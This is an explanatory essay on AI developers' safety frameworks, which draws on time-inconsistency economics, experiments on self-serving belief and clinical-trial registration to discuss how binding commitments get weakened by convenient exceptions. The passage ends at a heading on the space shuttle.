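# Safety frameworks fixed in advance: binding commitments, rules for changing them, and convenient exceptions

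## What an AI safety framework is and what it commits a developer to

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which capabilities it regards as dangerous and what it will do when one of its models has them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These documents cover catastrophes and leave everyday harms, such as offensive output, to other policies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets the threshold for catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, with the caveat that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

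A company writes its framework before it has a model dangerous enough to trigger the stricter rules. When Anthropic drafted the first RSP in 2023, language models were little more than chat interfaces. Anthropic (2026) described the aim as dealing with risks that did not yet exist but could emerge rapidly. Writing early also gives the company time to change its mind. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause work unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an outside panel grades nine developers. How serious that is depends on what each company had promised, and the companies used the word "commitment" for quite different promises.

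### The parts of a framework

A framework starts from a threat, meaning a plausible route from an AI model to a disaster. Three threats turn up most often, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.)

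For each threat, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's late-2025 RSP was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's equivalent is the ability to give a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale".

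The companies' thresholds sound alike, but they do not all measure the same thing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' wording on cyberattacks and finds that OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would follow. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

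The developer next evaluates the model by testing what it can do. An attacker will try to get the most out of a model, so testers must do the same, using a version that does not refuse dangerous requests and giving it software tools. OpenAI treats any single round of such tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. The developer must also say when it will test. Anthropic's 2025 rule called for a preliminary check of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one the company had fully tested. A fourfold rise in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements was enough to require a new assessment.

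When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must add safeguards, which fall into two groups. Deployment safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from the model, and security safeguards stop thieves from copying its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anthropic arranges both into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL), which get stricter as the number rises.

Someone must then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision, which can include accepting any remaining risk. Google DeepMind's framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute objected that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

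The last part of a framework states what the developer will do if the safeguards are missing. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment until it can deal with the risk, while Amazon promises only to hold back deployment. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets an unusually exact threshold. It accepts a system for deployment only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and without one the threshold does little to limit what xAI deploys.

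### One if-then commitment, from test to decision

The threshold, the safeguards and the consequence together make an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to implement them.

The essay uses biological and chemical weapons as an example. A model crosses the threshold if it can advise a malicious person so well that an attempt to build and release a catastrophic weapon has a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. The developer of such a model may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store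 it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it. The two safeguards depend on each other, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse.

The ideal test of whether a model has reached that threshold would be to give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. The Carnegie Endowment describes several substitutes. Researchers can have novices attempt comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat channel, to learn where novices get stuck and what advice helps them. The cheapest and most common substitute is a set of questions on biology and chemistry. Answering questions is much easier than guiding someone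 through a weapons project, so a model that does badly is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may not be close to it. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by acting when the tests show that the threshold is near, before they show that the model has reached it.

Anthropic faced this situation in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the ASL-3 safeguards, but that the company began preparing them anyway. According to the same report, Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required those safeguards. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2.

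Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its model to refuse requests for help with weapons and defended it against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 called for protection against sophisticated non-state attackers. To meet the ASL-3 deployment requirements, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen both what users type and what the model answers.

Version 2.2 of the policy set out a sequence of fallbacks that would have applied if the safeguards had not been ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that offered the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If no interim measure sufficed, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the weakness was in security, it would delete the weights, and it would not train models of comparable or greater capability until it met the security standard.

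None of this happened with Opus 4. The case is decent evidence that a rule made in advance can get safeguards built, since Anthropic credits the RSP with pushing it to develop the classifiers. But the company also reports that ASL-3 came at reasonable cost, and it had the safeguards by the time it released the model, so we can learn little from the case about how the rule would have fared if the filters had been a year late.

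The "if" half of an if-then commitment has proved harder to apply than the "then" half, because it has depended on somebody's judgement about inconclusive evidence. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several other developers either announced early warnings or could not rule out that further testing would show a crossed threshold.

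### How frameworks spread

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* publicly proposed safety frameworks in September 2023, when the organisation was still called ARC Evals. It asked developers to specify the limits of what they could safely handle, the protections they relied on, their tests, what they would do if a limit was crossed, and some form of accountability. Anthropic had published its own policy a few days earlier with ARC Evals' help, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* recounts. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

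Also in May 2024, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish frameworks, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve developers with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The other eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish one, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also records. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no full framework from four of the nine developers it graded: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Z.ai (as Zhipu AI) and Mistral had both signed.

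A developer can have a framework without committing to much, though. All twelve in METR's count describe deployment safeguards, but only nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found a median score of about 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 percent. One of the paper's criticisms was that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

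### Four strengths of commitment

The weakest kind of commitment is a statement of intent, because it is hard to identify when a company has broken one. NVIDIA's framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't define when a pause would be necessary. Google DeepMind's first framework listed safeguards and thresholds but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each threshold required. The company planned a firmer mapping for a later version.

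A public goal is more definite. The company announces a target and reports whether it has met it, but does not promise to stop work if it falls short. Anthropic adopted this form in February 2026 for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of planned safety work. The company calls the items "public goals" rather than "hard commitments" and says it will openly grade its progress on them. Missing one would cause the company some embarrassment, which may be enough to make it shift budgets and staff.

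A rule that the company can amend is a stronger commitment. Examples are Amazon's statement that it will not deploy a model above its thresholds until it has adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's original promise to pause. While the rule stands, staff can cite it when a colleague wants to launch regardless. Its weakness is that the company can rewrite it, and all twelve frameworks in METR's count provide for updates. The Carnegie Endowment essay, which is broadly favourable to such frameworks, warned in 2024 against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

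The strongest commitment is a duty that outsiders can enforce. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the law as the first enforceable regulatory framework in the United States for the most advanced AI. The developer still drafts the thresholds, so a legally enforceable framework can be undemanding, just as a strict one can have little binding force.

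The Carnegie Endowment essay uses "if-then commitment" both for promises that companies make voluntarily and for requirements that regulators might enforce. The term can cover both partly because it refers to a commitment's conditional form, which leaves open who may undo it. The broad usage was also deliberate. METR saw company policies as a testbed for later standards and regulation, though not as a substitute for them, so voluntary documents took on the vocabulary of rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, from 2023, describes protocols the company was "unilaterally adopting" and, in the next sentence, its "commitment to pause". A company can change a unilateral promise without anyone else's consent.

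Companies probably also prefer the word "commitment" to "plan" out of self-interest, since it sounds firmer and they benefit from that impression as long as nobody tests it. The Federation of American Scientists thought the early frameworks were worth encouraging but worried that they could make government action seem less urgent.

### Escape clauses and loosening

Some frameworks include an escape clause, which names in advance the conditions under which the company may set a commitment aside. The idea is as old as the frameworks. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a developer could continue scaling up its models if it believed that rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Under the shorter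 version in the Carnegie Endowment essay, a developer may stop adhering if someone outside the system is close to building more capable models. METR's disclosure requirement is a considerable deterrent, since few companies would enjoy making that announcement, and the Carnegie version includes no such deterrent.

Loosening is any change that lets a developer do something the earlier text of its framework forbade. Examples include raising a threshold, dropping a required safeguard, and adding an escape clause. Using an escape clause that was already in the text is not loosening, nor is a revision that only clarifies the wording or makes a rule stricter.

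The definition leaves a gap where a framework's text is vague. In 2023 Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold depended partly on whether access to a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, and the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that reasonable people would disagree about what that meant. A company under pressure could decide that a given increase was not substantial and go ahead without changing its framework. Outsiders would find this hard to contest because companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anterola and colleagues observe.

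## The argument for deciding before the pressure comes

A developer that writes its framework early knows less about its future models than it will when it has to apply the rules, which seems like a reason to wait. The company could publish its aims without making specific promises, then judge each release on the evidence it has by then. It could still delay a release if that turned out to be the right choice.

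Economists debating whether central banks should follow fixed rules used to find this reasoning hard to answer. Until 1977, as *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a policymaker with discretion could always choose whatever the rule would have required. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott answered this argument, and later won the Nobel prize in economics partly for that work.

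### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people believed that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But everyone can see that once the houses exist, dams will be worth their cost and the government will build them. So people move in and the government builds the dams, which is the best choice open to it by then but leaves it with the outcome it wanted to avoid.

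In the two-period version of their model, citizens make a decision, x₁, in the first period, partly by predicting the policy, π₂, that the government will choose in the second. The government wants to maximise social welfare, S. If it can fix π₂ at the start, it takes into account that π₂ affects x₁. If it waits until the second period, x₁ is already in the past, and its calculation leaves out the term

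(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor measures how much citizens' early decisions respond to the policy they expect. The bracket measures how much those early decisions affect welfare, both directly and through later decisions, x₂. Unless one of the two is zero, the government will later want to depart from the plan that was best at the start. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. This can happen even if the planner is far-sighted and well-intentioned and nothing unexpected occurs.

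A safety promise has this structure whenever other people act on it. Suppose a government holds off legislating, or a researcher takes a job, because a developer has promised to pause if its safeguards are not ready. Once they have acted, the developer has had much of the benefit of the promise, and most of what remains is the burden of keeping it. If they foresee this, they will give the promise less weight from the start, so even a sincere developer will gain little by making it.

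This is only part of the worry about safety frameworks, though. A developer that drops a safeguard because a rival has launched is reacting to changed circumstances, and perhaps its priorities have changed too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) distinguishes Kydland and Prescott's problem, in which the planner's goals stay fixed, from an older one that Robert Strotz studied in 1956, in which the planner's preferences change over time. A safety framework may face either problem. It may also face one that neither model includes, if the developer misreads the evidence because one reading would now harm its interests.

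### Self-binding

The usual remedy is to restrict one's later choices. The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of this in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He told his crew to block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begged them to let him go.

Ulysses's plan depended on his crew, who could not hear the Sirens' song. An AI company has more trouble finding people who don't feel the temptation, since the employees who would have to enforce a pause often own shares in the company and want the launch too. Elster became more doubtful about applying the story to institutions, and in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he stressed that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind somebody else. A safety framework may also do this, by letting this year's executives and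 safety staff constrain next year's product team.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, was more interested in how binding oneself changes what other people do. One of his examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that this is the buyer's limit. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so $16,000 becomes his real limit and the seller has to take it into account.

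Both stories involve pre-commitment, which means making a choice in advance and making it harder to reverse later. A company can't tie itself to a mast, so it has to rely on penalties like Schelling's forfeit. It can publish the promise, hire people who would resign if it broke the promise, sign contracts that mention it, or support a law that enforces it.

Reputation is the least demanding of these. The Royal Swedish Academy describes later work showing that, under some conditions, a central bank can keep inflation low without a binding rule because it wants the public to keep believing its promises. A company that thinks its next model will settle who dominates the market has less reason to protect its reputation for keeping promises, because it expects little after that to matter. That is probably when outsiders would most want it to keep them.

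An imperfect commitment can still be useful. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best binding plan it can and then, with a fixed probability, gives in to temptation and breaks it. That probability can range from zero, which is full commitment, to one, which is full discretion. Most AI frameworks in force lie somewhere between the two.

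### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the losses from reversing a decision affect a developer's choice. A developer expects to lose 10 by waiting for safeguards. Releasing without them would do expected harm of 25, in the same units and including harm to other people. The developer therefore plans to delay.

Then a rival launches, and the loss from delay rises to 20. That alone would not change the decision, because 20 is still less than 25. But the test results are ambiguous, and the developer now judges the harm to be 12, so it releases.

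Now suppose the developer had promised in advance to wait, and that breaking the promise has a cost of its own.

| Situation | Cost of delaying | Judged harm | Cost of breaking the promise | Total cost of releasing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, before the pressure | 10 | 25 | none | 25 | Delay |
| Rival launches, evidence ambiguous | 20 | 12 | none | 12 | Release |
| Same, with a weak promise | 20 | 12 | 3 | 15 | Release |
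| Same, with a stronger promise | 20 | 12 | 10 | 22 | Delay |
| Harm really falls to 5 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 15 | Release |
| Same, with a very strong promise | 20 | 5 | 30 | 35 | Delay |

A breaking cost of 3 is too small to change the decision. A cost of 10 restores the original plan but still permits the release if better evidence shows that the harm is only 5. A cost of 30 mistakenly blocks that release too, so the company bears a delay costing 20 to avoid harm of 5. With these numbers, any breaking cost between 8 and 15 gives the intended result in both cases.

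The example assumes that 12 is the wrong figure, but the developer may have correctly learned that its model is less dangerous than it had feared. Releasing would then be right, and the promise would forgo a net benefit of 8 (20 minus 12). If the harm is still 25 and the developer has talked itself into 12, the promise prevents a net loss of 5. The promise is therefore worthwhile on average only if more than about 62 percent of such downward revisions are mistaken. That condition is demanding, but it is much easier to meet when the possible harm is larger. If the true harm in the bad cases were 100, the promise would be worthwhile even if nearly nine in ten revisions were correct.

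Much of the disagreement about binding commitments is over how bad the worst outcomes would be and how far to trust a company's judgement at the time of a decision. People will accept many wrongly blocked releases if they think catastrophe is a realistic possibility, but will mainly see the delays if they think it is remote.

Deciding early removes the pressure of the launch, but it also introduces a bias in the other direction. A company gives up almost nothing on the day it makes a promise, and a strict promise attracts praise, so the company may write down a harm of 25 when its honest estimate is lower.

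### When the other developer can respond

The example treats the rival's launch as an event the developer can't influence. Often the rival is also deciding whether to wait, and a promise can change its decision. The table below uses a new set of invented numbers. Each cell gives developer A's payoff and then developer B's, and higher numbers are better. The letter x is the payoff from releasing while the other developer delays.

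| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| **A releases** | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose first that x is 2, perhaps because customers avoid a model without safeguards when they can expect a safer one soon. Each developer would rather wait if the other waits. But each does badly if it waits alone, so if they distrust each other they may both release and get 1. A can prevent this by unilaterally promising to delay. If B is convinced that A will delay, B will delay too, because it gets 3 by delaying and only 2 by releasing. A then has no reason to break its promise, so even a modest commitment is enough, as long as B believes it.

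If x is 4, the lone releaser captures the market and the same promise backfires. B knows that A will delay, so it releases and gets 4 instead of 3. A gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have got without the promise.

Only a conditional promise works here, in which A commits to delay as long as B does and to release if B releases. B then gets 3 if both delay and 1 if both release, so it delays. But A would get 4 instead of 3 by releasing while B delays, so breaking the promise must reduce A's payoff by more than 1.

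Conditional promises are harder to use in practice than this makes them look. A has to know whether B is really delaying, but B may be training a model in private. With several rivals, one that refuses can release all the others from their promises. The condition also gives A a ready excuse, because A can usually describe some competitor's product as a breach.

The table includes only the two companies. When x is 4, A loses by delaying alone, but the public may still be better off with one unsafe model on the market than with two. Some people argue against delaying alone because a careful developer that falls behind loses influence over how the technology develops, leaving less careful firms to shape it. That could be right in a particular case, but any developer that would rather not wait can make the same argument, and each can believe that it is the careful one.

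A unilateral promise makes sense whatever the rival does if, even after the rival has launched, the harm from the developer's own release would outweigh the losses from delay. This holds for the developer in the worked example as long as the harm is 25. So it matters a great deal how the developer came to estimate the harm at 12 instead.

### How people come to believe convenient reasons

The developer need not be lying. Experiments on fairness suggest that people often sincerely come to believe what is convenient for them, or avoid finding out what would be inconvenient.

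In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between two payouts. One gave the participant $6 and an anonymous stranger $1, and the other gave each of them $5. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 74 percent chose the equal split.

In a second version the choosers still knew that A would give them $6 and B would give them $5, but they didn't know what the stranger would get. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case A was better for both people. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button. Forty-four percent did not click, and 86 percent of those took the $6. Among the people who did click and found that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 25 percent took the $6.

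Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann mentions another interpretation, in which some participants think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help, and so are not deceiving themselves. Under either interpretation, uncertainty would weaken the rule in much the same way for a developer with ambiguous test results.

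Later studies have supported the finding. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on the original paper, confirmed it with a double-blind design. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, finds that 40 percent avoid easily available information about how their choices affect others. Altruistic behaviour is 15.6 percentage points lower when people can avoid this information than when they are given it.

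*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) pools 14 studies that used the original game and reports an ignorance rate of 45 percent, with individual studies ranging from 16 to 73 percent. The rate rises under time pressure and falls sharply when the information appears by default and people must act to avoid seeing it. Some settings, including several Norwegian samples, show no effect, and elsewhere part of the ignorance may be inattention.

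Judging the harm as 12 is closer to misjudging a fact one has looked at than to avoiding a fact, as these participants did. An experiment by James Konow, which Spiekermann also describes, is a closer parallel. Participants stuffed ten letters each into envelopes. Konow then arbitrarily assigned some of them a rate of 55 to 75 cents a letter and others 25 to 45 cents, and told them that the rates had nothing to do with performance. The better-paid member of each pair divided the joint earnings and kept 59 percent on average.

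Konow next asked the same people to divide money between two strangers who had the same pay rates as the first pair. The participants now had nothing to gain, but on average they still gave more to the better-paid stranger. A control group that did only this second task divided the money equally. After excluding choices that did not fit the theory, Konow found the bias in 39 percent of participants. It seems that some people who had used a poor argument to keep more money came to believe it, although Spiekermann allows that they may instead have identified with the stranger in their own position.

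The same kind of bias can hurt the people who have it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments in which negotiations failed because negotiators had self-serving views of what was fair. In one experiment, undergraduates and law students tried to settle a simulated lawsuit over a road accident. Their forecasts of what the claim was worth and their ideas of a fair settlement both favoured their own side, and the size of the bias strongly predicted failure to settle. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found a similar bias in a bargaining task where failure to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money.

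Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias to people evaluating information selectively, and report that it can be reduced. If they are right, asking executives to be honest will not help much, because they already think they are. Deciding what a test result will mean before anyone has seen it should help more.

All of this evidence may be a poor guide to how companies behave. The participants were mostly university students who decided alone, in a few minutes, with a few dollars at stake and no continuing relationship with the person affected. A company decides through committees, over weeks, with lawyers and journalists interested in the result. These differences could make things better or worse. Spiekermann thinks that groups make biased beliefs easier to hold, since a person is more comfortable holding them when all his peers share them. But a company can also pay some of its staff to look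 for problems and bring in outside testers who have no stake in the launch.

The percentages don't apply to companies either. The worked example needs the share of a company's downward revisions that are mistaken, and we can't infer that from the 44 percent of participants who left a button unclicked. The experiments make convenient belief a serious possibility, even without bad character. To find out how often it happens in companies, we have to look at what companies have done.

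### Four routes to a convenient exception

An exception to a rule is convenient when someone finds or accepts the stated reason for it because the rule has become burdensome. Convenient exceptions to a safety framework can arise in four ways, which differ mainly in how easily outsiders can see them.

The company can amend the rule. If it publishes the new version, critics can compare it with the old one, so amending the rule is the way of breaking a promise most likely to bring the full consequences. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to economic rules should take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. Two years would be a long time for an AI framework, given how quickly Anthropic's models outgrew its biology tests.

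It can also reinterpret the text without changing it. Words such as "substantially" and "significantly" make this easy, and people tend to interpret norms in ways that suit their interests. In an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez that Spiekermann reports, one player could propose an equal split of $10, an $8–$2 split in his own favour, or a coin toss between the two. The coin toss seemed fair to 81 percent of proposers but only 51 percent of recipients. Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to keep rules simple enough that any departure is obvious. xAI's numerical limit meets that standard, whatever its other weaknesses.

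The third route is to keep the rule and its meaning but judge that the model is below the threshold, so the rule does not apply. The company usually decides which tests to run and how to interpret inconclusive results. Failing to run an awkward test is the nearest equivalent to leaving the button unclicked in the laboratory. A framework that requires testing on a fixed schedule makes finding out the default, the same change that sharply reduced avoidance in the laboratory.

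Finally, the company can accept that the model is dangerous but judge its safeguards sufficient. This may be the hardest judgement for outsiders to check, because it is a prediction about attackers who have not yet tried to get past them.

Spiekermann's distinction between beliefs about norms and beliefs about facts fits these routes fairly well. Reinterpretation changes what people think the rule requires, whereas the last two routes change what they think is true of the model or its safeguards. None of the three looks like a broken promise, so the company may escape the penalty for breaking one. In the worked example, a penalty of 10 for breaking the plan holds the developer to it only if the developer has to admit breaking it. If the developer can decide that the model is below the threshold, and faces criticism worth only 2 for doing so, it compares 14 with 20 and releases the model.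 Making amendments more burdensome could therefore push a company toward these less visible routes.

Each route is also a proper way to reach a correct decision, since some rules are badly written and some models really are below the threshold. To tell these cases from convenient exceptions, one can ask whether the company would have accepted equally weak evidence for stricter safeguards, and whether anyone had thought of the reason before the rule became burdensome.

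### Flexibility and escape clauses

A rule can fail simply because the people who wrote it did not foresee the situation. The Royal Swedish Academy argues that workable monetary policy rules have to be simple and so cannot respond to unexpected events, and that discretion may do better if those events are large enough. Orphanides (1999) reaches a related result, finding that adopting a rule is best only under certain circumstances in a model where discretion gives a central bank useful flexibility.

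This objection has some force for AI, where thresholds and tests quickly become outdated. It resembles the case Holden Karnofsky made against rigid commitments when Anthropic removed its pause commitment in 2026. A rule that listed every contingency and the right response to each would answer the objection in principle, but nobody can write one for technology that doesn't exist yet.

Central banking offers two other answers. Once firms and workers have agreed on wages, a burst of unexpected inflation reduces unemployment, so a government has a motive to create one. Workers know this and expect higher prices from the start, and the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. In a standard version of the model, which the Royal Swedish Academy sets out, the resulting inflation is

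π = α(1 − k)u* / γ

where u* is the normal rate of unemployment, k is the fraction of it that the policymaker aims for, α is how strongly unemployment responds to surprise inflation, and γ is the weight the policymaker puts on avoiding inflation. Doubling γ halves inflation and leaves unemployment where it was. Kenneth Rogoff concluded in 1985 that a government should hand monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

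A developer could do something similar by giving the release decision to people who weigh the harm more heavily than its executives do. If they counted harm double in the worked example, a judged harm of 12 would count as 24 against a delay of 20, and they would wait. A harm of 5 would count as 10, and they would release. These are the same decisions that a breaking cost of 10 produces, but nobody has to bear that cost. This works only if the executives can't easily overrule or replace the people deciding.

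Rogoff's banker also has a drawback, since someone that averse to inflation will do too little when a severe shock hits the economy. Susanne Lohmann proposed a remedy in 1992, in a model where the government appoints a conservative central banker but keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would harm the government. In ordinary times the harm would outweigh the benefit, so the banker's policy stands. In an extreme shock the benefit would be greater, and the banker, knowing this, accommodates the government, so the escape clause affects policy even if the government never uses it.

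The higher the penalty for using the clause, the more extreme a case has to be before the developer uses it. In the worked example, the developer sets the rule aside when the loss from delay minus the judged harm is greater than the penalty. With a penalty of 10, the developer keeps to the rule when the gap is 8 and sets it aside when the gap is 15. If there were no penalty, the developer would be back to using its own discretion. If the penalty were too high, the developer would never use the clause, and might break the rule openly or abandon it. Real institutions have used waivers and suspensions of this kind, including NASA before shuttle launches and the European Union with its budget limits.

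Lohmann's government incurs a penalty whenever it dismisses a banker, because everyone can see the dismissal. A developer's use of an escape clause needs to be just as visible, and the disclosure requirement in METR's 2023 proposal would have made it so. But a company that had to declare its own scaling unsafe would have a strong incentive to conclude that its model was below the threshold and that it didn't need the clause. An escape clause that carries a penalty therefore works best when someone other than the developer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

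## Advance rules in drug trials, shuttle launches and European budgets

AI safety frameworks date only from 2023, so few have come under real pressure yet. Medical researchers, NASA and the governments of the European Union have been binding themselves with advance rules for much longer, and we know what happened when those rules became inconvenient. The outcome depended a lot on who could grant an exception and who would hear about it.

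### Drug trials

A trial of a heart drug can measure dozens of things, including deaths, strokes, blood pressure and the width of an artery. If the researchers can choose the main measure after seeing the data, a useless drug may look effective by luck. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large in at most 5 percent of trials. Half of those flukes favour the drug, so a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to help on any one measure. With ten unrelated measures, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent. With twenty, it is about 40 percent.

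Registration is meant to stop researchers from changing a trial's outcomes after seeing the results. Before the trial starts, they enter its outcomes in a public, time-stamped register and name a primary outcome, the measure on which they will judge the treatment. A 1997 law created the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and leading journals later made registration a condition of publication. The pressure to change outcomes also comes largely from journals, because editors prefer positive findings.

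Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease from before and after advance registration became standard. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government funder, supported all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered in advance, and 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, all were registered in advance, and only 2 (8 percent) found a significant benefit.

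In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could have presented almost half the trials as successes, which is not far below the earlier rate.

However, Kaplan and Irvin say that their before-and-after comparison does not support a causal conclusion about registration. They found little support for some other explanations, such as later drugs being tested against more effective treatments, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the NHLBI had become more involved in running the trials.

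The outcomes that trials measured also changed. By a rough count from the paper's list of trials, 10 of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are usually easier to improve than death rates. Few of the later trials used such measures. But successes also became rarer among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, with about 7 of 14 finding a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards, so the change in outcomes explains only part of the fall. Registration probably contributed too, but these data can't show how much.

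Researchers can also register one outcome and then report another. In late 2015 a team based in Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, comparing each article with the researchers' original plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report in *COMPare* that 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that called for a correction. The articles correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes not declared as new, an average of more than five per trial.

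Under CONSORT, a reporting standard that all five journals endorsed, researchers who changed an outcome during a trial only had to say so and give a reason. The COMPare team counted every declared change as correct reporting, without judging the reason. It also added two outcomes to its own study late and declared them. But the trial articles declared only about 14 percent of their new outcomes.

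The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, with an average delay of 150 days, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

Many of the changes may have been harmless, and the letters contained no claims about motives. But an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials where researchers had checked this. Anyone with a few hours could catch a switch, because the original plan was usually public and dated, but the researchers who made the switch risked little if they were caught.

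### The launch constraint on the space shuttle

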